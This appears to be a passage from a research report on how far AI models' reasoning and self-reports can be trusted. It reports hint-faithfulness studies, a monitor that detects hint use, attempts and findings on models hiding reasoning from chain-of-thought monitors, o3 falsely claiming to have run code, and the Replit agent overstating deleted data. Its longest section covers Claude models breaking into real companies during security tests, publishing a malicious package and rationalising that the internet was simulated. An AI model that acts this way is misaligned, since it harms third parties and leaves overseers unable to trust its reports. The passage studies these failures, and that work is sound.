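| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | 39% | 38% |
| DeepSeek R1, 2026, judged by Claude | 74.8% | 20% |
| DeepSeek R1, 2026, phrase search | 91.6% | 8% |

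For R1 alone, estimates of how often the reasoning is silent about the hint range from 8 to 38 per cent. Silence ordinarily means that the hint does not appear at all, so the phrase search is the more suitable of the two 2026 measures. But Young's hints were unusually explicit, and an investigator dealing with a subtler influence should not count on the reasoning mentioning it 91.6 per cent of the time.

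How often a model mentions a hint also depends on whether the hint helps. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model mentioned strong harmful hints in 94.6 per cent of cases and helpful hints in fewer than 2 per cent. R1's failure to mention a helpful hint is therefore almost no evidence that the hint had no effect. But R1 rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had a helpful hint, so the way a model works can show an influence that its written reasoning never mentions.

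### Editing the reasoning instead

Hint experiments test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues instead cut or corrupted the reasoning to test whether it affected the answer at all. Later researchers used the same method to work out which steps in a chain of thought matter most.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a flaw in using this test to identify which steps matter. In common collections of mathematics problems, the worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24." Garcia gave a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, the problems together with these solutions. Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered the model's accuracy by 76 percentage points, which seemed to show that the model relied mostly on the last steps. Garcia then deleted only the line stating the answer and repeated the test. This time,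 corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points.

The model had mostly been copying the last line. Garcia confirmed this by giving models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. Models with about 7 billion parameters, from several families, almost never gave the right answer. The effect was weaker in larger models. Qwen 2.5-32B repeated the wrong answer in only about 1 per cent of cases, so the effect may be small in today's largest models.

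Garcia's result is about how models read a finished solution and doesn't show that the steps are useless while a model is writing them. When Garcia checked models partway through their own reasoning, fewer than 5 per cent had settled on their final answer.

In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested when models depend on their written reasoning by corrupting it. They gave four small open-weight models the same exam questions in eight languages and replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite. On questions that mainly tested knowledge, this shifted the model's confidence in about 4 per cent of its answers in English and 35 per cent in Yoruba, a language with far less text for models to learn from. They found no such trend on questions that needed reasoning in any language, such as mathematics and logic.

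Their explanation is that a model ignores a mistake in its written reasoning if it can recall the fact, but has to rely on that reasoning if it can't. One weakness of the comparison is that the models produced usable output for 97 per cent of questions in English but only 35 per cent in Yoruba. The idea could still help explain why the effect of editing the reasoning varied widely between tasks in Lanham and colleagues' experiments.

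### METR's reply

METR applied a similar idea to the hint experiments in August 2025. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" with almost no reasoning, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. If the model had to work out what the hint meant, some of that work should appear in the text. This also helps to explain why Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, since the hints were still easy to use.

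METR first measured how much reasoning each hint required. It showed models the hint alone and told them to answer immediately, without writing anything else. If a model was at least 99 per cent confident in the right answer, METR called the hint trivial for that model. If its confidence was 1 per cent or less, METR classed the hint as requiring a chain of thought. The three Anthropic hints METR tested this way (the professor, the metadata and the marking code) were trivial for every model.

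METR then wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. In one, a note attached to a code change gave the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To rule out lucky guesses, METR paired the hints with competition-level mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and kept only the problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts without a hint. If the model solved one of these problems when given a hint, it had almost certainly used the hint.

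Models often ignored the hints and kept trying to work out the mathematics themselves, so METR wrote a prompt telling them to use whatever they were given. METR also kept only hints that each model used reliably.

METR judged the reasoning by two standards. The strict one, like Anthropic's, required the text to acknowledge using the hint. The relaxed one also accepted text that showed every major step in working the hint out, even if it never called it a hint. Models did not reliably meet the strict standard, even with difficult hints. Of the 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use the hint, METR found three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard, and even in those the model may have solved the problem without using the hint.

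METR also tested whether another model, OpenAI's o3, could detect the use of a hint when shown the mathematics problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the hint. It correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that had used a hint and 96.2 per cent of those that had not. The reasoning often did not mention trivial hints, but o3 still detected about 99 per cent of the runs that had used them.

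It could do this because it did not have to take the reasoning at its word. A correct answer to a very hard problem, with no working that leads to it, is suspicious whatever the text says about where it came from. If the detector clears a run, and the prior odds are again even, the probability that the model used a hint is:

0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 96.2) ≈ 0.7 per cent

The corresponding figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's silence was 43 per cent. An investigator learns much more by checking whether the reasoning could have produced the answer than by looking for an admission that something else did.

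These numbers probably make the detector look better than it is. The runs with hints used problems that were too hard for the model, while the runs without hints used problems it had solved at least once in ten tries. The detector may have picked up on that difference in difficulty, which would not exist in ordinary use. METR acknowledges that the two groups had different kinds of prompt.

False alarms also matter more when hint use is rare. If one run in a set of 1,000 used a hint, the detector would catch it and wrongly flag about 38 others, so about 97 per cent of the flagged runs would not have used a hint. The detector could narrow down the runs that somebody needs to examine, but a flag would be weak evidence that any particular run had used a hint.

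### What the reply leaves open

METR accepts that simple influences may not appear in a model's written reasoning. Its examples include flattering a user, letting someone's race or sex affect how the model reads their CV, and behaving slightly differently during a test. People often want this kind of behaviour explained. The finding that models write out difficult arithmetic does not help a rejected job applicant learn why the model marked them down.

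The relaxed standard also allows a model to misstate where its information came from. In one of METR's examples, the hint reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This passes because the text contains the whole calculation, even though it gives a false account of why the model did that sum.

Tasks that need written reasoning today may not always need it. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of tasks models can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. In Dhoot's tests, most models needed to write out their working to multiply two multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. How difficult a hint is therefore depends on the model, so evaluators have to measure it again for each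 new one.

Dhoot did find some support for METR on more recent models. When a hint required calculation, silent use fell close to zero, and the worst model, Qwen3-32B, was only 5 percentage points above its baseline. That may be partly because some models couldn't work out the hints or were less likely to follow them. In a further test with five families of harder hints, models usually wrote out their working even when they could have managed without it. Silent use never exceeded 30 per cent for any combination of model and task. Because these models didn't need to write the steps down, further training could remove the habit without making them worse at the task.

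METR also tried to make models hide their working. Expert prompt writers spent 119 hours trying, including by telling a model to think like a caveman and to feel its answers from trees and stars. They lowered the rates for easy hints but could not hide the use of hard ones, and the detector easily identified the strange reasoning that resulted. METR notes that it used only prompting and that training might work better.

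Newer models may also be better at hiding their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra-class models could evade the company's chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, largely in tests that instructed them to do so. These tests don't establish how often the models hide their reasoning without such an instruction. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

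## Arithmetic and tool use: what Claude and o3 said they had done

Hint experiments can show that a model left out something an experimenter put in the prompt. They reveal much less about how a model reaches an answer when the prompt contains no planted hint. For one very simple task, researchers have traced the calculation inside a model and compared it with the model's own explanation.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, Claude said it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. Schools teach this method and it gives the right answer, but Claude had used a different one.

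### How Claude added 36 and 59

As a language model reads text, its internal units take on numerical values called activations. To make these easier to interpret, the researchers trained a substitute for parts of Claude. It approximates Claude's activations using 30 million "features", most of which are inactive at any moment. The researchers labelled features by looking at what activated them. They could be unusually thorough with addition by running all 10,000 problems from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and seeing which ones activated a given feature.

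For 36 + 59, they found two main paths working in parallel. One estimates the size of the total, with features for numbers around 36 and around 60 leading to a feature for totals near 92. The other deals only with last digits, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a total ending in 5.

Neither path contains the answer, but together they leave one good candidate. The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95:

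92 − 85 = 7

95 − 92 = 3

The closer one is 95. Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so an estimate within five of the true total is enough to pick the right one. The real circuit is less tidy and includes a path of intermediate precision.

Claude's explanation was partly right. It did use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, but it did not carry. Carrying requires adding the ones before settling the tens, and Claude estimated the total without first working out the last digit. The researchers also checked whether asking the question in conversation had made Claude switch to the school method. They traced the calculation in that conversation and found the same features active.

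Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arises because Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without any such examples. Claude's answer that it carried the one is what a person who had never seen inside it would have guessed, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave reasons that anybody might have given.

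### Interfering with the calculation

The substitute model provides only hypotheses about how Claude works, so the researchers tested them on Claude itself. They set one group of features at a time to the negative of its usual value and recorded what changed.

When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path stopped working but the estimate near 92 stayed mostly intact. Claude confidently answered 98. The tens digit was unchanged, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if Claude had added the remaining 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 is 12. Claude answered 91, and the researchers warned against reading much into the exact digits.

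The answer 98 doesn't rule out carrying, because someone who misread 36 as 39 and then carried correctly would also get 98. The activations are better evidence, because if Claude had been carrying, disrupting the ones should also have disrupted its work on the tens, but the features for the rough total barely changed.

The researchers also found the 6-and-9 feature active in places that didn't look like sums. One was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to supply the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998. A mislabelled feature would be unlikely to produce exactly the error its label predicts in such a different setting. Nikankin and colleagues had also found that other language models add using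 collections of rough rules instead of one orderly procedure.

However, the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. It doesn't explain how Claude selects which earlier words to draw information from, which for some prompts is the most interesting part. The substitute also reproduces Claude's activations imperfectly. People have to label the features and can mislabel them. For example, the researchers at first thought the 6-and-9 feature meant "the total ends in 5".

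These problems don't make Claude's account of carrying believable, because the interventions support the circuit in that case. But in 2025, understanding what Claude did with a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work, so nobody could have audited a day of a coding agent's work this way.

Anthropic also asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily compute. Claude claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When they gave it a problem that required the square root of 0.64, they found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. The lack of evidence for a cosine calculation is suspicious, but the method captures only a fraction of what happens inside Claude and may have missed it.

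### The programs o3 said it had run

A claim to have used a tool is much easier to check than a claim about mental arithmetic. In April 2025 Chowdhury, Johnson, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which reports their tests of an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no way to run code in these tests, but it often said that it had run some.

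When a user asked o3 for a large prime number, it gave a number and said it had tested it with a Python program. The user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, but o3 still claimed to have run the program and said it had made a mistake copying out the result. It then said it could no longer recover the real prime. In another conversation, o3 claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the numbers into its answer.

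After people noticed the behaviour, the researchers used an AI investigator to try to elicit it in further conversations. They collected more than a thousand conversations in all and used software to search them for similar claims. They also found such claims in OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, and less often in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are not reasoning models. Because the investigator was trying to provoke false claims, its success rate would overestimate how often ordinary users encountered them.

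However plausible its excuse, o3 never ran the program. A model can run a program only by issuing a tool call to the software around it, and o3 had no tool to call. These conversations contained no tool call and no result. Checking whether the number was prime could not have settled the question. A composite number shows that something went wrong, but the cause could be a copying error, which people who run programs do make.

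This argument depends on having the full transcript. The o3 that OpenAI released in ChatGPT could run Python, so the same claim might have been true there, and a user who saw only the final answer could not have known whether it was. The argument also works only for actions that must go through the surrounding software. If o3 had said it tested the number without using a tool, the missing tool call would not have disproved the claim, and checking it would have required a method like the one Anthropic used on Haiku.

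Even if o3 had made a tool call, the call would have shown only that o3 asked for a program to be run. Checking o3's account would still have meant comparing the program's output with o3's description of it. When Claude told its operators in the 2025 spying campaign that it had obtained working passwords, it may well have made real tool calls and misreported the results.

### Why a model might invent a tool

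Transluce proposed several causes without establishing which mattered most. Models learn from text in which people describe running programs, so "I ran a script" is a natural answer when someone asks how they got a number. They may also go along with the assumption in a user's question, such as "What did you run it on?", which implies that the model ran it on something.

Other suggestions concern how OpenAI trained its reasoning models. Training that rewards correct final answers gives a model no reason to admit that it can't solve a problem, since a guess is sometimes right. A model that practised with a code tool might also keep acting as if it had one after the tool is gone. It might get more answers right by imagining what a program would print, in which case the reward would encourage the habit.

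The researchers also pointed out that OpenAI's reasoning models did not keep their chain of thought from one turn of a conversation to the next. When a user asked o3 how it had found the prime, the model had access to its earlier answer but not to the reasoning behind it. An honest reply would have been "I don't know", but o3 gave a plausible account of its method instead.

That would make o3's first false account confabulation. Its later excuses look more like lying, because each one protected the story from a new objection. But a model that takes its earlier statements as true would produce the same excuses while trying to make sense of them. If o3 really had tested the number and the number turned out not to be prime, a copying error would be a sensible inference. The transcript proves that o3's account was false, but it can't show whether o3 was lying or trying to make sense of its earlier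 statements.

### When the Replit agent said the data was gone

The Replit agent made the opposite mistake in July 2025 by reporting more damage than it had done. Jason Lemkin, the software entrepreneur whose database it had deleted, asked it whether he could recover the data with a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state. According to his account, quoted in the AI Incident Database, the agent said that a rollback was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

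Fortune describes the recovery slightly differently, saying that Lemkin retrieved the data manually. In both accounts, the data still existed and the agent was wrong to say that he couldn't recover it.

The agent could have found the right answer without any insight into itself. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback would undo database changes, including those made by the AI. The agent may never have looked at the guide. Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options, and the outcome is consistent with either explanation.

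People tend to believe a speaker who admits to something damaging. Connor Moucka's guilty plea in the Snowflake case deserved extra weight partly because it exposed him to decades in prison. Replit's agent faced no penalty for admitting that it had destroyed everything, so its admission didn't deserve that extra weight. The admission and the agent's remark about panicking may both have been just the kind of text a model is likely to produce after a disaster.

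Lemkin could easily test the agent's claim by trying the rollback. If he had believed the claim, he might have rebuilt the database by hand or given up on it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded to the incident by announcing improvements to the rollback system and automatic separation of development databases from those used for live customers. Fortune adds that Replit was also working on a mode that would let the agent plan without touching live code. These changes limit what an agent can destroy and make the damage easier to undo, which is more useful than getting the agent to describe the damage better.

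### Planting a thought and asking about it

So far the models' accounts of themselves look like guesses, some of them bad. But experiments have produced evidence that models can sometimes detect what is happening inside them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (October 2025), describes a way to test this. An experimenter puts a known concept into a model's activations and then asks the model whether it notices anything.

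Lindsey found the activation pattern for "bread" by recording a model's activations when asked to talk about bread, then subtracting its average activations when asked to talk about other words. Adding this pattern back during an unrelated conversation pushes the model towards the concept without putting the word in the prompt. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

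Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey injected the concept at the most effective strength, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. To succeed, the model had to report an injection before it mentioned the word, so that it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text, and it also had to name the concept. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the commercial Claude models claimed to detect one.

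Lindsey also considered whether the injections made Claude more inclined to say yes, and found that they didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose usual answer was no. Claude also didn't seem to claim an injection just to have an excuse to mention the word. When the prompt invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still detected 18 per cent of injections in 50 trials.

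With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3 per cent. The likelihood ratio of a report from Opus 4.1 that it detects an injected thought is then at least:

0.20 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 7

That is much better evidence than o3's claim about its laptop. But the setting was artificial, and the model had been told what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42 per cent of trials with an injection and 20 per cent of trials without one. Only two of the 50 answers given under injection suggested that it had detected the concept itself. An investigator asking an agent why it deleted a database is in a position more like this one, because the investigator has no list of possible causes to offer.

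Even the successes contained details that nobody could verify, such as Claude's descriptions of some injected thoughts as intense or unnatural, which may have been embellishment. In one failure, Lindsey injected "ocean", and Claude denied detecting anything but then remarked that the ocean remained calm.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. If Lindsey had also planted the concept of bread in Claude's activations before that point, Claude could accept the word as its own choice and defend it. The best Claude models sometimes noticed the inserted word, which qualifies Amii's warning that models can't tell edited reasoning from their own. The results also mean that someone with access to a model's activations could get it to claim responsibility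 for words it never chose.

### What the detections amount to

Several groups repeated the experiment in 2026 on models whose activations anybody can inspect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) tested 500 concepts on Google's Gemma3-27B and found that the model detected injections at modest rates, with no false alarms under several differently worded prompts.

The ability depended on training. Before Gemma's developers trained it to act as an assistant, it claimed to detect an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one, so its answers were no guide to whether one had occurred. Another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, could first tell whether there was an injection after a stage of training that compares preferred answers with rejected ones. Training it just to imitate good answers hadn't produced this ability.

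Macar and colleagues then traced part of the mechanism. Gemma has features that promote the answer "No" by default. Injecting a concept activates other features that suppress the first group, allowing a "Yes". Largely separate parts of the model, in later layers, identify the injected concept.

They suspected that Gemma had also learned to deny having thoughts at all, so they removed the pattern of activity that makes it refuse requests. Under the settings they used for this comparison, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from zero to 7.3 per cent. Suppose that an injection is as likely as not. The probability that one took place, given Gemma's answer, would be:

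| Version of Gemma | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100%, if false alarms are truly zero | 47% |
| With refusal removed | 90% | 28% |

The ordinary model's "no" is nearly useless, much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's silence about a hint was. Removing refusal makes a "yes" slightly less trustworthy and a "no" considerably more informative. Adding a small trained adjustment to Gemma raised its detection of concepts not used in that training by 75 percentage points, without increasing false alarms. An ordinary model's answers may therefore understate what it can detect.

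*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could detect that something had been injected but could not reliably identify what it was. Their wrong guesses were often common, concrete words such as "apple", and they needed less text to detect an injection than to name it correctly. An investigator might reasonably believe such a model when it reports that something is wrong, but ignore its account of the cause.

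*Can LLMs Introspect?*, by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, questions whether the models detect interference with their activations at all. In Lindsey's design, every injection also put the model in an unusual state, so a model that could detect only that something was unusual would score just as well. The paper added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without an injection. Four open models frequently reported injections in these trials, even when the instructions told them to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt.

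This is a strong objection to the claim that the models observe their own thoughts. It matters less to someone who only wants a warning, because a smoke alarm is useful even if burnt toast also sets it off. But investigators usually want to know the cause, and those four models were often wrong about it.

The ability also depends on wording. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether models could detect concepts that researchers had injected earlier in a conversation. Giving Llama-70B a document with information relevant to introspection lowered its accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, while the same kind of document helped the smaller Qwen-32B. Investigators therefore cannot assume that a way of questioning that works on one model will work on another.

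### Training models to confess

Another approach is to reward models for reporting their own misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version, which trains a model to follow its normal answer with a separate confession of any broken instructions or unintended shortcuts. OpenAI scores the confession only for honesty and scores the answer separately, so a model that cheats is not penalised for admitting it.

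A model can accurately report what it did without introspection, by reading the transcript. If it deleted a failing test and reported that all tests passed, the transcript shows the deletion. Confession training gives the model an incentive to report what it finds there.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reported an average false-negative rate of 4.4 per cent. This sounds as if models confessed to more than 95 per cent of what they did wrong, but OpenAI was counting how often a model both misbehaved and failed to confess, as a share of all runs. The proportion of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how much there was. If a model misbehaved in 60 per cent of runs, it would be:

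4.4 ÷ 60 ≈ 7 per cent

If it misbehaved in only 20 per cent of runs, the same figure would mean:

4.4 ÷ 20 = 22 per cent

The false-negative rate doesn't count false confessions either. A model that confessed after every task would have a false-negative rate of zero, but its confessions would be worthless as evidence. False confessions are a practical concern. The Replit agent confessed to destroying backups that still existed, and the models Mehta told to report hints appeared to report them in most questions that had none.

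Confession training also depends on a person or program that can recognise an honest account. A grader with the transcript can see that o3 never ran a program and mark down a confession that claims it did. If Claude 3.5 Haiku confessed to carrying the one, a grader with only the transcript would have no reason to mark it down, because the transcript doesn't show how the model added the numbers.

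## Claude's break-ins at real companies, 2026: when a stated belief was set aside

A transcript can show whether a model ran a program, but not whether the model believed what it wrote at the time. Anthropic faced this problem in the summer of 2026, when it found that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had mostly written that these systems were part of the exercise, and two had written that the whole internet was a simulation. Anthropic accepted this explanation in July and withdrew it in September.

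### The four incidents

Anthropic measures its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a made-up scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". In all four incidents, the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet. An outside firm called Irregular had built those environments. The prompts did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

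In the incident that most concerns Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to examine them. One of the systems leaked a login, which Claude used to enter a security company's database.

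In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted an account. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target shut down on schedule, then stopped when it recognised the company's name. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, tried to quit the exercise with a command that didn't work, and ended up inside somebody else's machine.

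Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A search of 141,006 runs found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which Anthropic discovered in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

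The journalist Hakan (2026) reports in *Edition 14* that a member of an online group that tracks AI agents correctly identified the PyPI package, apparently in notes written about a month before the member posted them in September. This corroborates the upload, but it is not evidence of what the model believed at the time.

### Anthropic's first explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out on 30 July, before the company knew of the fourth incident. It explained that Claude had attacked real systems while wrongly believing they were part of the exercise. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model and carries out its tool calls.

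This was a reasonable first guess. The prompts had said there was no internet access, and people who design such exercises often add realistic details, so a convincing website is weak evidence that the site is real. But according to the July report, Mythos 5 had written early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the websites' security certificates, and partly because the systems gave the date as 2026. The certificates were genuine and the date was right. The LessWrong post *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* objected to this defence of Claude, arguing that people need to think harder about a model's beliefs when its reasoning is motivated.

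In its report of 9 September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and attributed the mistake to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. It now saw two failings in the models. One was biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

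The new reading also changed which model looked worst, from Opus 4.7 in July to Mythos 5 in September. Opus 4.7 had written that its target was real and carried on, while Mythos 5 had written that its target wasn't real. An investigator who takes such statements at face value may judge a model more harshly for describing its situation accurately.

### The same evidence out of context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 was able to recognise the real internet by showing separate copies of it the results of the run's tool calls, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, and asking whether each was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies labelled 79 per cent of the results as real. In its reasoning during the original run, Mythos 5 clearly labelled only three results, about 1 per cent, as signs of the real internet. It attributed 72 per cent to the simulation and didn't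 address the question for the other 27 per cent.

The comparison probably exaggerates the bias. Anthropic asked the copies a direct question, while the original was working on a task and had no particular reason to comment on each result. The copies also hadn't seen the prompt's statement that there was no internet access, which gave the original a legitimate reason to expect a simulation.

But that statement could not justify the belief indefinitely. Suppose it left only a 1 per cent chance that the internet was real, or odds of 1 to 99, and that each new sign was just twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven signs would then make the real internet more likely than not:

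(1 ÷ 99) × 2⁷ ≈ 1.3

The calculation is too generous because it treats the signs as independent, when one very thorough simulation could produce many of them. Still, Mythos 5 took about 1,850 more actions after reaching the internet and never systematically tested whether the internet was real. It tended to treat realistic details as proof that the simulation was elaborate. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

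### Questions at different points in the run

Anthropic also cut the transcript at many points, inserted a question from a person and recorded Mythos 5's answer. Nobody had asked these questions during the actual run. Shortly after it first decided to upload the package, Mythos 5 acknowledged in about 88 per cent of answers that its actions might affect real systems. The figure fell to around 15 per cent by about action 250 and was close to zero when the package went live.

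Mythos 5 became less willing to acknowledge the risk after committing to the plan, although the accumulating evidence that the internet was real would have made an impartial reader more willing. The figure then jumped to about 40 per cent after a compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a long transcript with a summary. Only the text given to the model had changed, so its answers probably depended heavily on how that text described the situation.

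Mythos 5's answers also depended on who was supposed to be reading them. When Anthropic described its question as a private note that the operators wouldn't see, the model acknowledged possible harm 27 per cent of the time instead of 13. A model that kept its doubts from people would behave like this. But calling a question private also suggests that there is something to hide, which could change the answer, and Anthropic found that other changes in wording affected the answers too. It regards the effect of privacy as small.

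When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and said it was certainly in a simulation. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent.

Anthropic argues that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. That doesn't quite follow, because a speaker can sincerely change its mind, and a model may have no settled belief to report. But the question gave Mythos 5 no new evidence about the target and only pointed out that the earlier answer was hard to reconcile with continuing.

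### Changing what Mythos 5 saw

If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the internet was a simulation, making the internet look more real should have made it attack less. Anthropic tested this by resampling, which means running a model again from a chosen point in a transcript, often after an edit.

One starting point was action 67, where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload. Anthropic added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, and let the model continue for five turns. The share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed near 45 per cent. If both figures describe the same set of reruns, the two groups must overlap by at least:

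88 + 45 − 100 = 33 per cent

In at least a third of the reruns, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real and went ahead. In one rerun, it wrote that the package index looked real, or else like a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless". Anthropic also started reruns from an earlier point, action 58, when the model was still exploring. In those reruns, the rate of out-of-scope actions stayed between about 74 and 89 per cent, whichever evidence the model saw.

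These results are hard to reconcile with the July explanation. If Mythos 5 could start writing that the target might be real without becoming less likely to act, its stated belief in a simulation was probably not the main reason it acted.

Mythos 5's belief did affect its actions when no room for doubt remained. In another set of reruns, Anthropic added a line stating that a host was on the public internet and was not a replica. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of the reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. It seems to have needed near-certainty to stop, while a serious doubt would have been enough for a careful person.

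Another edit suggested a cause that Mythos 5 hadn't given. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when it read the reminder immediately before its next step, but only 40 per cent of the time when three turns of its own activity came in between. Because the reminder was the same in both cases, Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model keeps doing something because it has been doing it. The other two models Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern.

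Resampling has a weakness here, because each rerun inherits everything the model did before the edit. Some of the bad behaviour in the reruns may just continue what was already in the transcript. The edits may also have been unconvincing, and so may the later tool results, which another Claude model made up.

### Reading Mythos 5's activations

All these tests depend on what Mythos 5 wrote or did. Anthropic also used two tools that read its activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns a model's activations into a short English description. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a particular word.

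Anthropic found 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings a simulation in its reasoning. In 44 of them (19 per cent), the NLA description indicated that something was real, though Mythos 5 expressed no doubt in the nearby text. For example, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, but the NLA description referred to a real one.

The template lens found slightly raised signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" when Mythos 5 was describing a simulation. They occurred at 11.6 per cent of positions in those sentences and 8.2 per cent in comparable text:

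11.6 ÷ 8.2 ≈ 1.4

With a ratio that small, one such signal is very little evidence of a hidden doubt.

Anthropic also ran the NLA on answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless. In 103 of 2,430 answers, about 4 per cent, the NLA's descriptions repeatedly suggested rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that the tool may only have been describing the text, since Mythos 5 was arguing in these answers that it was in a simulation, and it would probably have continued its task.

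That explanation works less well for the 44 passages, because the description and the text disagreed. But NLAs can confabulate, and Anthropic doesn't say how often they give a "real" reading when a model is actually in a simulation, so nobody can work out a likelihood ratio. Anthropic calls the internal readings inconclusive on their own and only "weakly suggestive" that Mythos 5's statements did not reflect its internal state.

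### The model that tested its surroundings and stopped

The internal research model also concluded that it was in a simulated internet, but it investigated first. It spent about 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) deliberating and running tests. Some results pointed to a simulation, such as replies that came back implausibly fast.

The model's reading of the results was still biased. A separate copy judged 66 per cent of them to be signs of the real internet, while the original had judged only 31 per cent that way. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model concluded in 75 per cent of the replays that it was in a simulation, so the original conclusion was not a one-off error.

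When Anthropic later asked the model about its bias, it admitted at least some in every answer, and admitted it fully in 60 per cent. In 28 per cent of answers it also changed its mind and said that the internet was real. But the question was leading. Anthropic told the model that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality, then asked whether that was biased, so a model inclined to agree with its questioner would say yes. Models don't always agree when asked such questions, since Mythos 5 admitted bias in its own run only about 23 per cent of the time.

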